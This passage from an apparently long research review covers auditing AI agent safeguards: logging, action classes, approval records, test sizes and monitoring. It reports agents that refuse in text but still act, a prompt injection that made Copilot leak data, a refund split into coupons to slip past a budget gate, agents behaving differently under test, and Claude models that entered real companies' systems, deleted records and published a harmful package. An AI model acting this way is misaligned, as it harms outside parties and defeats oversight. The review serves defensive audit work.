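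A rule that always names the last step was therefore right in 67% to 96% of cases, depending on the set of runs, but it performed near chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting each method's gain over the best rule that doesn't read the record. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

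### How far task failures resemble safety failures

The 66 failures with a confirmed step most resemble the storage example, because in both, one action makes the right outcome impossible. They made up nearly 40% of the airline failures but about 2% of the retail ones. Most failures in this research are wrong answers or unfinished work, with no attacker involved.

A safety failure can also occur when the agent completes its task. An agent that deletes the live database may have done exactly what it set out to do, so a method that checks for departures from the task could find nothing wrong. The investigator's job is otherwise easier, because the tool log usually shows the harmful command. The investigator still has to find out why the agent proposed it and why each safeguard let it through. A monitor that raises no alarm, like an agent that gives up, leaves no harmful action to find.

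Auditors therefore can't use the benchmark scores to estimate how often an AI investigator would identify the safeguard that failed. The finding about inputs should apply better to safeguards, because anyone judging a safeguard's decision needs to know what information it had.

### Filed reports against raw documents

When agents belong to different companies, an investigator may have only the reports the agents filed, with no shared trace. These reports can contain conclusions as well as observations. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested what an AI auditor does with the conclusions.

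Six agents in turn certify an order's raw material, manufacture the product, inspect it, ship it, receive it at a distributor and receive it at a shop. Each agent can use only its own company's tools. It files a report on its step, but the other agents never see the report, so each agent forms its own view. In every faulty run, Arslan planted one defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. The defect entered equally often at each of the first five steps but never at the sixth, because no later agent could have noticed it there. Each faulty run had a twin without the defect, which made it possible to count false alarms.

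Arslan ran the experiment with GPT-4.1 Mini and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, for 57,600 runs each. The data did not support the study's original hypothesis that agents that share responsibility would raise fewer alarms as more companies joined the chain. The results about the auditor come from descriptive and exploratory analyses, some of which Arslan later repeated under plans fixed in advance.

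The auditor, a third model called Qwen3-30B, read either the agents' reports or the raw documents from the same faulty runs and named the step where the defect entered. When it read reports, in 95% of runs it chose a step that some agent had suggested. This worked tolerably well with Claude's suggestions because they were often right. But when a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step 95% of the time.

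Arslan then deleted only the clause in each report that said where the agent suspected the problem began, and kept the alarm, the type of problem and the agent's written observations. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step.

| Agents, and whether any had named the true origin | Full reports | Reports without the suspected origin | Raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, none had | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
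| GPT-4.1 Mini, at least one had | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none had | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one had | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The 4.1% is far worse than guessing. A random choice among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time, and always naming the most common true origin in that group would be right 31% of the time. The auditor scored 60.3% on the same runs when it used raw documents, but the agents' wrong suggestions misled it. Deleting the clause raised its accuracy to 45.2%, recovering most of the loss. The remaining gap means that the reports had other shortcomings too.

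Arslan checked several other explanations for the gains. One was that the agents' written observations had revealed the true origin. Excluding the runs where they did left the gain for GPT-4.1 Mini unchanged and reduced the gain for Claude from 27 to 20 percentage points. Another was that the auditor had changed from one day to the next, which Arslan ruled out by repeating both conditions together in random order.

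More capable auditors had the same weakness. Given reports from GPT-4.1 Mini that contained no true suggestion, GPT-5 was right 5.0% of the time with the clause and 28.1% without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 13.5% of the time with it and 52.5% without it. Both experiments are simulations with planted defects, so the size of the effect in a real supply chain is unknown.

The auditor showed the same dependence in clean runs. When told in the prompt that a defect might or might not exist, it made no accusation in any of the 7,996 clean runs where every agent had stayed silent. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34% of GPT-4.1 Mini's runs and 63% of Claude's. Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly relayed the agents' claims and did little to check them.

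The wording of the question also mattered. When an earlier prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, the auditor agreed in 62% and 83% of the clean, silent runs. Asking an AI auditor to find "the failed step" makes the same assumption, so anyone who does this should also test the auditor on clean records.

### When to withhold the agents' conclusions

Deleting the suspected origin helps when the agents are wrong and can hurt when they are right. Arslan writes the net effect on the auditor's accuracy as:

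Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(correct) × Δ(correct)

P(correct) is the share of runs in which at least one agent names the true origin, and P(wrong) is the rest. For GPT-4.1 Mini's reports, deletion changes accuracy by +41.2 points when the agents are wrong and −14.7 points when they are right. Suppose the agents are right in 40% of runs:

Δ = 0.6 × 41.2 − 0.4 × 14.7 = +18.8 points

If they are right in 90% of runs:

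Δ = 0.1 × 41.2 − 0.9 × 14.7 = −9.1 points

The two effects cancel when the agents are right about 74% of the time. Claude's agents were close to their own break-even point, and deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy, from 63.2% to 63.5%. For GPT-4.1 Mini, whose agents were right in about 40% of the runs in the table, overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%, about half the gain the formula gives. The overall figures don't match a weighted average of the two groups, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

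The break-even point also varies between settings. Arslan repeated the test on a chain of software vendors who build, test, scan and release a program. Deletion raised accuracy by 48 and 61 points when the agents were wrong, and had no clear effect when they were right. In that setting, withholding the conclusion would be sensible even with fairly reliable agents. A company can't know whether the same is true of its own records without planting defects in them and measuring both effects.

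Arslan recommends keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from its auditor without destroying them. This seems sensible for safeguards too, although none of these experiments tested it on them. A gate's verdict is a conclusion about a command, so an AI investigator could judge the command from what the gate received before reading the verdict.

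### What each layer's record must contain

The investigator still needs the verdicts to tell which layer acted, but a verdict means little without the input behind it. In the guard-share experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the text-only guard's verdicts on images suggest very poor judgement, but its inputs show that it never received the images. Missing input calls for a different connection to the guard, rather than the better guard that poor judgement would require.

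The record should also include the settings, because a lenient threshold can let through an action that the classifier scored as risky. Where a gate or a person can authorise an action, it should also include the approval source, which the next section covers.

The model's version is easy to overlook. In Yang's study, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of 112 batches, although Yang had requested the newer Claude Opus 5. Twelve of the 50 followed a refusal, but for most, the only sign of the switch was the field that named the model on each call.

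The substitutions were also uneven. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud and infrastructure set, but 50% and 32% in the other two, so comparing the judge's accuracy across the sets would partly have compared two models. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches from the version that answered most often, but that would have discarded half the harmful actions, so Yang reported the results both ways. The GPT-5.5 verdicts, which Yang took from an older collection, had no field identifying the model that answered, so any substitution there is undetectable.

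Other researchers have had similar trouble. In its first round of tests, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit of commercial models, didn't store the name of the model that answered. When the results later changed, the researchers could only suggest a new version as an explanation. The problem also occurs when researchers run models on their own computers. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), the program that ran the models replaced two of their files partway through a comparison. The researchers had recorded the versions only at the start, so their original report identified the wrong files. They now plan to record the version with every response.

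*HarvestBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic publishes dated identifiers only for its older models. A request for Claude Sonnet 5 returns the name "claude-sonnet-5" and no build number. The version field would therefore show a switch to a differently named model, as it did for Yang, but only the provider can supply evidence of a change to the model behind the same name.

Switching models can also hide the fact that a safeguard acted, as when Claude Fable 5.1 passes a request to an older model. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) describes a service that can switch models when the first provider refuses a request for content-moderation reasons.

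### Logs, documentation and tools

A stack's own logs leave out much of its surrounding context. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need. The last column applies this list to the storage example.

| Kind of information | What it includes | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System and user prompts, outside material, the inputs and outputs of filters and other components, the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, timestamps | Whether the agent ever looked up the database, and what the gate read |
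| System documentation and access | Exact versions, settings, change logs, and access to the same model for re-running the incident | Whether a recent update had changed the gate |
| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, how the agent gained access, errors, the tool's state before, during and after use | Whether the token allowed deletions, and whether the database was live |

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public accounts show that Copilot's filters caught neither the malicious email nor the outgoing data, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or identified it as suspect and followed it anyway. Each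 explanation would require a different repair. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for the fix.

The model's written reasoning needs the most caution of these because, as they point out, it isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. It can suggest an explanation for the investigator to test by running the model again.

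### A written refusal and the action that follows

An agent can still make a tool call after refusing a request in text, because the program that runs it can prompt it for another step. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven older models access to files and asked each to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

Six of the seven models refused in writing. Four of those six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then used their tools anyway. In the run that Yu and colleagues describe in detail, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code to remove the record. The seventh model, Mistral-7B, wrote no refusal but took no unsafe action.

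An auditor who read only the text would have counted six safe outcomes, but only two models both refused and made no tool calls. The study is a small pilot with one attempt per model on this task, and its scoring rule counts any tool call as a failure, even one that only reads a file, so it can't show how often current agents refuse in text but still act. But a single case is enough to show that a refusal in a transcript doesn't prove the agent took no action.

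To find out what happened, the auditor has to compare the text with the tool log and with the state of the database before and after the run. These records should come from the system around the agent, since the agent's own account may be wrong. A later section describes a real investigation involving falsified transcripts.

### Privacy and security

Keeping records this detailed is risky. Prompts and tool outputs can contain medical details, passwords and trade secrets, and a company that stores them all creates a valuable target for thieves. Logs of a guard's inputs, scores and thresholds would also help an attacker work out what gets past it.

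Ezell and colleagues answer part of the objection by separating what a company reports from what it keeps. An incident report would contain redacted logs, the exact system version and the settings that aren't sensitive. The company would keep the complete logs for a limited time and show them to investigators on request. As of August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents with access to a user's accounts. For a serious incident, investigators could examine the model on the company's premises or through a restricted interface, without taking a copy.

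A company can also store a hash, a short code computed from a text. If anyone alters the text, it will produce a different hash. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that keeps only hashes of its prompts and responses unless a user asks it to save the full text. An investigator who gets a copy of a prompt from elsewhere can use the hash to check that it is genuine. But nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash, so this check works only if someone has kept a copy.

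The privacy objection is much weaker for a layer's verdict, its threshold, the model version and the time, which reveal little about the user. Together, these fields can show which layer acted and under which settings. A company could keep them for years and delete the prompts after a month. An investigator who started after the prompts were deleted would still know which layer let a command through, but might not be able to judge whether it should have.

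Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that developers restrict who qualifies for these agreements. But customers with the strongest claim to confidentiality, such as hospitals and banks, may also have the incidents that most need investigating. It might be better for these customers to keep the full records themselves and for the developer to hold only the hashes.

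## Testing and recording different classes of action separately

Even with good records, an overall compliance rate can be misleading. Suppose the storage agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 9,900 are file reads and 100 are deletions. None of the reads breaks a rule, but 20 of the deletions do. The agent's overall compliance rate is 99.8%, but its rate for deletions is only 80%. If it read twice as many files the next month and again broke rules in 20 of 100 deletions, the overall rate would rise to 99.9%.

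*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because violations lie in the tail of an agent's behaviour, where an average can hide them. It treats any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. Adding up risks instead of averaging them can give too much weight to many minor ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a weight, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. In a plain sum, eleven read-only tools would count for more than one tool that can wire money, so the paper limits how much the number of tools can add to the total.

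An auditor who reports each class of action separately avoids both problems, but the results then depend on how the auditor draws the classes.

### Ways to divide actions

| Divide by | In the storage example | What this division can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effect and reversibility | Reads, edits with a saved copy, permanent deletions | Whether anyone allowed the action |
| Approval source | A person, the conversation, an automatic policy | How much harm the action can do |
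| Component | The agent that searches, the agent that deletes | Harm that arises from what one agent tells another |
| System boundary | Actions that leave a lasting change, reach someone else or deliver a result | Reads that should not have happened |

Companies often divide actions more simply, by tool name. GitLab plans to let project owners set each of its Duo agent's tools to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". This is easy to administer, but the same database tool can run a harmless query or delete a table, so any single setting will be too strict for the query or too lenient for the deletion.

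Classifying actions by their effect is usually the best way to start testing safeguards, because an action's effect determines how much harm it does if a safeguard misses it. An auditor can then subdivide the dangerous classes, for example by counting deletions approved by a person separately from those approved by a policy.

### What the agent can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. Read-only calls are R0. A call is R1 only if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. They must have a full record of that state and existing authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. R2 allows the restored state to differ in a limited way that the user accepts. Destructive calls that stay inside the system are R3 by default. R4 covers deliberate disclosure to outsiders and any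 call that the classifier doesn't recognise.

By these criteria, PocketOS's deletion was not R1, because the company depended on Railway to recover the data. Railway later added a delay to API deletions, which made the same call much easier to reverse. An action's class therefore depends on the system around it, and auditors need to recheck the class when that system changes.

They also need to test the recovery itself. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an old copy of a file wiped out edits that someone else had made since. Dropping a table that the agent had created could erase a newly added row, even though the database then looked as it had before the agent acted. Both recoveries would have passed a test that only compared the restored state with the original.

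### Seven classes with a safe default for each

A gate can also use an action's class to decide what to do instead. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) defines seven classes and pairs each with a safe default. The gate checks the conditions in the order shown and uses the first that applies.

| Class | Condition | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds someone outside the system, such as an email's recipient | Pass it to a person |
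| High-value payment | Moves more money than a fixed cap | Prepare a draft for a person to approve |
| Low-value payment | Moves money, up to the cap | Carry it out |
| Destructive | Overwrites or removes data irreversibly | Record the proposal only |
| Modifying | Changes existing data reversibly | Show the change without making it |
| Adding | Adds data without altering what exists | Carry it out |
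| Read-only | Changes nothing | Carry it out |

In the storage example, the reads would go ahead, the email would go to a person, and the deletion would only be logged. Chen's gate doesn't always apply the safe default, however. It prices each action in the four restricted classes, with the price intended to cover the loss the action might cause, and carries out the action if the price fits within the remaining budget. The cap on low-value payments doesn't grow with the budget, so a company can't have large refunds treated as low-value payments by setting aside more money.

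Chen tested the gate on a task very similar to the storage example. Three models had to retire a database table that looked unused but was still needed, and in a second task they had to remove outdated rows. Deleting the table required a budget of about 6,400 units. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented all losses across the 30 runs. With a budget of 6,500, two models each deleted the table in all five runs, and the third deleted it in two of five.

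The low-budget result was almost guaranteed, because each harmful action required more than the 500 units available. A budget that small would also block a necessary deletion, so the result doesn't show that the gate can tell necessary deletions from harmful ones. Chen describes the experiment as pilot-scale.

An auditor should count referrals to a person separately for each class of action. In one version of the gate, refused deletions of a table go to a person, and the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.0 such referrals per run. The task with outdated rows produced none, because its safe default is to show the change. If a company reported one total for both tasks, readers could not tell which refusals reached a person.

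### Actions at the system's boundary

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, separate boundary actions from all other actions. A boundary action is a complete message or tool call that has not yet been carried out and could do at least one of three things: change another system or send information to another party, leave a lasting change, or deliver a final result. The classification depends on what the action could do, not the tool's name, so a command-line call that deletes a file is a boundary action, but one that lists files is not.

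The researchers collected 479 runs in which Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex had acted on false or hostile material planted in its surroundings. They paired each with a harmless run of the same task, giving 3,112 boundary actions. An AI auditor had to pass or block each action after seeing everything up to that point, but not the action's result.

With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, the method blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. The strongest competing method, using the same model, blocked 44% to 47% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 16% to 33% of the others.

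These pooled figures hide large differences between kinds of work. With GPT-5.5 as the auditor, the method caught 68% of the harmful actions in the Codex runs overall but only 33% in code review. It wrongly blocked 14% of the other actions overall but 95% in one set of office tasks, where the user had forbidden new files but the agent's loaded instructions required one. The labels covered only harm caused by the planted material, so writing the file was labeled acceptable, but the auditor blocked it for breaking the user's rule. Those false alarms came at least partly from a disagreement about which rule the auditor should enforce.

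The benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded, and the researchers wrote the labels themselves. An AI model found the boundary actions and may have overlooked ambiguous ones. The researchers also replayed finished runs, so the results show where the auditor could have stepped in, but not what the agent would have done next.

For the storage agent, this definition would remove hundreds of reads from the test and leave the email, the deletion and the final report. That saves a lot of work, but an agent that opened salary records it had no reason to see would take no boundary action until it wrote something down or told someone.

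### HarnessAudit and separate checks on access and disclosure

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to find violations of that kind. A harness is the software that runs one or more agents, gives them tools and passes messages between them. The test has 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering, most of them involving several agents with different roles. All the requests are harmless, and the risk comes from nearby records and tools that the agents could use but shouldn't. A run has three phases:

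1. **Setup.** One file describes the task. The agents receive the goal, their roles and their tools. From the same file, the software derives rules that it hides from the agents: which tools each role needs, which it must not use and which are unnecessary, which records it may touch, and what it may tell the other roles.
2. **Execution.** The software writes every tool call and message to an append-only log, to which it can add entries but whose existing entries it never changes. It also saves the state of the environment before and after the run. Nothing scores the agents while they work.
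3. **Judgement.** After the run ends, a program loads the hidden rules and compares them with the log. It looks separately for forbidden or unnecessary tools, improper access to records and other resources, and information that reached the wrong recipient.

The permission checks never rely on an agent's own account of what it did. For Claude Code and Codex, the software builds its log from session files that those programs write. So an auditor who copied the design would have to make sure the agent can't edit those files.

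The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness. The table shows three of them, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Model and harness | Tools | Resources | Information flow | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

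Resource access was the lowest of the three safety scores in all ten combinations. Agents seldom chose an obviously wrong tool, but they often used a plausible one to reach data outside their task. The combination that completed the most work, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, was among the weaker ones on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 0.41 in the results table, although the paper's text gives the best score as 0.32.

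Each serious violation subtracts 0.30 from a score and each minor one 0.15, until the score reaches zero. Four serious violations therefore give a score of zero whether the agent took ten actions or a thousand. Harmless reads can't dilute the result, as they did in the 99.8% example, but longer tasks are more likely to score badly. In the researchers' comparison, the tool score fell from 0.91 for single agents to 0.64 for teams, and the resource score fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Teams also take more actions, which probably explains some of the drop. An auditor can avoid both the dilution and the bias against longer tasks by reporting the number of violations next to the number of actions in each class.

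The agents also never saw the rules, and using a tool that the annotators considered unnecessary counts as a minor violation. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent disobeyed an instruction. The agent may only have strayed from the shortest safe route.

The storage agent used a permitted tool on the wrong database. HarnessAudit counts such errors in a score for the quality of the agent's actions, which GPT-5.4 judges, but not in its three safety scores. An auditor who looked only at the safety scores could overlook the deletion.

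### Who or what approved the action

Langfuse, a platform for tracing AI applications, has a built-in agent that can automatically approve some of its own tool calls, based on the start of the tool's name, a list of permitted tools or a policy for the user's role. These approvals were not logged until 2026, when a change added an approval source to the record of each tool call. This field records whether a person approved the call, the conversation had already authorised it, or a policy approved it automatically. The change did not affect which calls run without a prompt, but auditors can now find them.

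Suppose the storage company requires a person to approve every deletion, and its log shows 100 approved deletions. If the log also records the source of each approval, the auditor might find that 15 came from a person, 25 from the conversation and 60 from a policy. The 15 comply, the 60 do not, and the other 25 comply only if a request to tidy the storage counts as a person approving each deletion, a question the company should have settled when it wrote the rule.

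This field takes little work to add, because the software has already determined the basis for approving the call and only has to record it. A company can also improve its records this way without first settling whether its policies are too permissive. However, the field can't show whether the person paid attention.

### Approvals that cover one exact action

An approval is only useful if it covers the action that actually runs. In the design that Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, describes, a reviewer signs a pass for one exact request, including its target and contents. Just before the request goes out, a gate rebuilds it, compares it with the pass and marks the pass as used. Wang sets out how approvals should work when actions are related:

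- **Dependent actions.** Permission to prepare a software deployment doesn't cover the deployment, and permission to deploy doesn't cover a message to a new recipient.
- **Repeated actions.** A used pass can't authorise a second attempt, and a changed request needs a new pass even if the change makes it smaller.
- **Batched actions.** A reviewer may consider related requests together, but each one needs its own pass and its own recorded outcome.
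- **Compound actions.** If another system carries out several changes as a single request, the approval must describe all of them. Software may not bundle calls that could run separately just for convenience.

Wang proposes rules for dependent, batched and compound actions but hasn't tested them as a way of sorting an agent's actions. Wang did test the rule on repetition in two ways, running each test once. In one, eight processes tried to use the same pass at once, and one succeeded. In the other, eight processes with different passes competed for a limit of three actions, and three succeeded.

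Wang also wrote 1,360 test requests that a gate should refuse. A check of only the operation and the resource allowed 1,300 of them, while the full check allowed none. Most of the requests had the right operation and resource but something else wrong, such as altered contents or an expired policy, so this result doesn't estimate how often such a check would fail in practice. Still, "approved to write to this folder" is a much weaker record than "approved to write this file to this folder".

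Batches also affect the auditor's counts. If the storage agent deletes 40 volumes with one command, its log may show one action. Before counting, the auditor has to decide whether that is one deletion or 40, and then count violations by the same rule.

### A test plan for the storage agent

The company could combine these ideas into one audit:

1. Before testing, write down the classes, the rules for each, and the highest acceptable miss and false alarm rates. The storage agent might have five: reads within the task, reads outside it, reversible changes, messages to people and irreversible deletions.
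2. Collect harmful and harmless cases for every class. A random sample of 300 from the month's 10,000 actions would contain only about three deletions, so the auditor has to sample each class separately.
3. Run every layer on every case in a disposable copy of the system, and record each verdict, with referrals to a person in their own column.
4. Report misses and false alarms by class, both for each layer and for the whole stack, along with the number of cases.
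5. Take a sample of live actions from each class and check the approval source and the exact action approved.

Reads outside the task need their own class because of HarnessAudit's findings on resource access. They might look identical to ordinary reads in a log that records only the tool used, so the company also has to record which files each task requires.

The third step tests the safeguards under the same conditions, but some harmful actions it includes may never arise in practice because the target model would not propose them. The auditor can run the agent itself on a smaller set of complete tasks to measure how often it proposes such actions.

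### How many tests each class needs

If a layer misses a share p of harmful cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough cases that a layer with a 1% miss rate would catch them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

That means 299 tests without a miss, or about 1,500 for five classes.

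| Harmful tests in a class | Misses | Miss rate that the result rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% or more |
| 100 | 0 | 3% or more |
| 299 | 0 | 1% or more |
| 473 | 1 | 1% or more |

Measuring false alarms with the same precision would take another 1,500 harmless cases. If the company also wants 95% confidence that all five statements are true together, it would need about 460 harmful cases per class, or 2,300 in total.

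The company could save money by setting different targets for different classes. If a 5% miss rate is tolerable for the four less dangerous classes, they need 59 harmful tests each and deletions need 299, for a total of 535. It should set these targets before seeing any results, and someone with authority over the risk should approve them.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so 299 versions of one test that differ only in the database name provide much less evidence than the table suggests. Wang's 1,360 requests come from 68 scenarios, each written for four settings and repeated five times. Zero errors in 1,360 independent tests would rule out an error rate above roughly 0.3%, but zero errors in 68 would rule out only rates above about 4%. Wang warns that the cases are closely related and that the narrower range is only descriptive.

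### Actions that fit more than one class

Even careful people disagree about how to classify actions. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings from the reversibility project's draft list and chose the same class for 75, a more severe class for 67 and a less severe one for six. Many of his disagreements with the draft came from questions the definitions had left open, such as whether an outsider might notice a change and who can reverse it. His review wasn't independent, because he is one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested. The draft also differed from tool makers' labels for their own tools in 118 of 481 cases.

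These disagreements can change a result considerably. Suppose that 20 of the storage agent's 100 deletions broke a rule, and that 50 of the 100 had a saved copy, including only two of the 20 violations. The violation rate for deletions is 20% if the auditor counts those 50 as deletions, but 36% if the auditor counts them as reversible changes.

Classes are still useful when their boundaries are unclear, as long as the auditor shows how much this affects the results. Two people can label the cases independently before the test, and the auditor can report the results under both sets of labels. For a live gate, it is safer to use the stricter class when the class is unclear. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts unrecognised calls in R4, and when Chen's gate can't interpret a proposal, it reserves the largest amount that any of up to five plausible readings would require.

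### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A system can also do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Chen tested a $500 refund, which the gate counted as 675 units against a budget of 500 and refused. When Chen split the refund into ten $50 coupons, each fell under the cap for low-value payments, and the gate released all ten without counting them against the budget.

Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and pricing the total. For totals above $50, the price is 1.5 times the excess, so the price of ten coupons totaling $500 is 1.5 × (500 − 50), or 675 units, the same as for the single refund. The gate also prices the whole set before it releases any part. Chen has shown that this works on the test case with a fixed time window, but has not shown that it works in a live payment system.

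Scoring a sequence by its worst step would not have helped, because each of the ten coupons looked harmless on its own. *POLAR* (2026) uses this method, giving a whole sequence the reversibility score of its least reversible step. This prevents a long plan with one irreversible deletion from looking safe on average.

Another approach lets earlier actions change the class of later ones. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, once an agent has read data, any call that could send data out moves to R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded attacks through a gate that applies this rule. In the 29 attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the gate would have asked for approval in all 29, while a gate that only separates reads from writes would have asked in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, approval requests rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. The gate caught all 11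 additional attacks because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. The runs all used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

AI judges may not notice such sequences unprompted. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) grades agents' runs on a seven-level scale according to whether the worst action was reversible, reached another party or gave someone new access. The top level is for chains of increasingly serious harmful actions. Three AI judges agreed closely with a rule-based program on most runs, but all three graded every such chain two levels too low because they graded only the worst single action. The test included only a few of these chains, but auditors should still test sequences as a separate class, with their own test cases, and not assume that a judge that grades single actions well will also recognise a pattern.

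### Agents that behave differently in tests

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. HarnessAudit hides the scoring rules, so the agents it tests can't tailor their behaviour to particular checks, but they might still guess that the customers and records are invented.

Test awareness is less of a problem for the other layers. An auditor can feed a gate actions recorded in real use, with their original context. The agent took those actions before the test, so its awareness of the test can't have affected them. A language model that serves as the gate could in principle recognise a test too, but real cases contain fewer clues than cases written for the test.

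But a recording can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. In Chen's experiment, models averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals after their first refusal, and the most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. Replay also can't show what the agent would do with more freedom. One of Chen's models often left the table intact even when the budget allowed deletion.

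An auditor therefore needs both recorded actions and live runs, and can compare them by class. If the storage agent proposes one irreversible deletion in every 1,000 tasks during tests but one in every 50 in real use, the test results are a poor guide to what it proposes in use, although the gate's miss rate on recorded deletions may still hold. The difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent was behaving strategically, because the test tasks may have differed from the real ones.

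### Classes chosen to flatter the result

A company could also define its classes to make its results look better. If it combined the 100 deletions with 900 file edits that broke no rules, it could report 98% compliance for "changes to data". Or it could split off the hardest deletions into a class with only 20 tests. If those tests found no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, but a reader may notice only the reported rate of zero.

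The choice of what counts as a success can have the same effect. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence that removed risky tools cut the measured success rate of attacks from 40% to zero. But in one of about 50 defended runs, the agent sent information to an outsider through a tool that the defence had left in place and the benchmark's check did not cover. A second defence lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but runs at the two most serious levels of harm rose from one to three. These numbers are too small to show that the second defence makes severe harm more likely, but they are a good reason to publish severity alongside the success rate.

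Auditors can limit this freedom by fixing the classes in advance, basing them on effects and publishing the number of tests in each. They should also publish the raw counts so readers can merge or split the classes and recalculate the rates. Where a law or contract separates kinds of action, the company should not be allowed to merge them.

Sometimes an auditor discovers only after the test that a class of actions is flawed. Liu, Han and colleagues found that some office tasks had conflicting instructions, so they recalculated the false alarm rate without the 91 affected actions. GPT-5.5's rate on the Codex runs fell from 14% to under 8%. They labelled this an after-the-fact analysis and kept 14% as the main result.

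## How Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 incidents changed

The audit proposed for the storage agent runs every layer in a disposable copy of the system, which is safe only if nothing connects the copy to the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests that lacked this isolation. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the environments. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

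Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, copied the real company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost its assigned target, entered an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped after recognising a real company's name.

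In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside party's machine. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for ending it didn't work.

The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene, but most of the safeguards around the models were missing or faulty.

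| Layer | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Network isolation | Broken; neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the models could reach the internet |
| Production safeguards | Off on purpose, because the tests measure what the model can do without them |
| Live monitoring | Absent; Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs |
| Instructions | Faulty; they wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to look |
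| The model's own training | Present; these were not helpful-only versions |

"You do not have internet access" describes the environment, so if it is wrong, it does not prohibit the model from using the internet. Under the rules for testing partners in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), prompts must state such boundaries as instructions, for example that the model should not access the internet.

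### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had arguably reasonable grounds for thinking the targets were simulated, because the prompt described them that way and such exercises often include realistic details. It inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish the package.

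Anthropic also compared the three models and found that the oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest, the research model, stopped. This was consistent with newer models behaving better, although Anthropic cautioned that three uncontrolled cases couldn't establish a trend.

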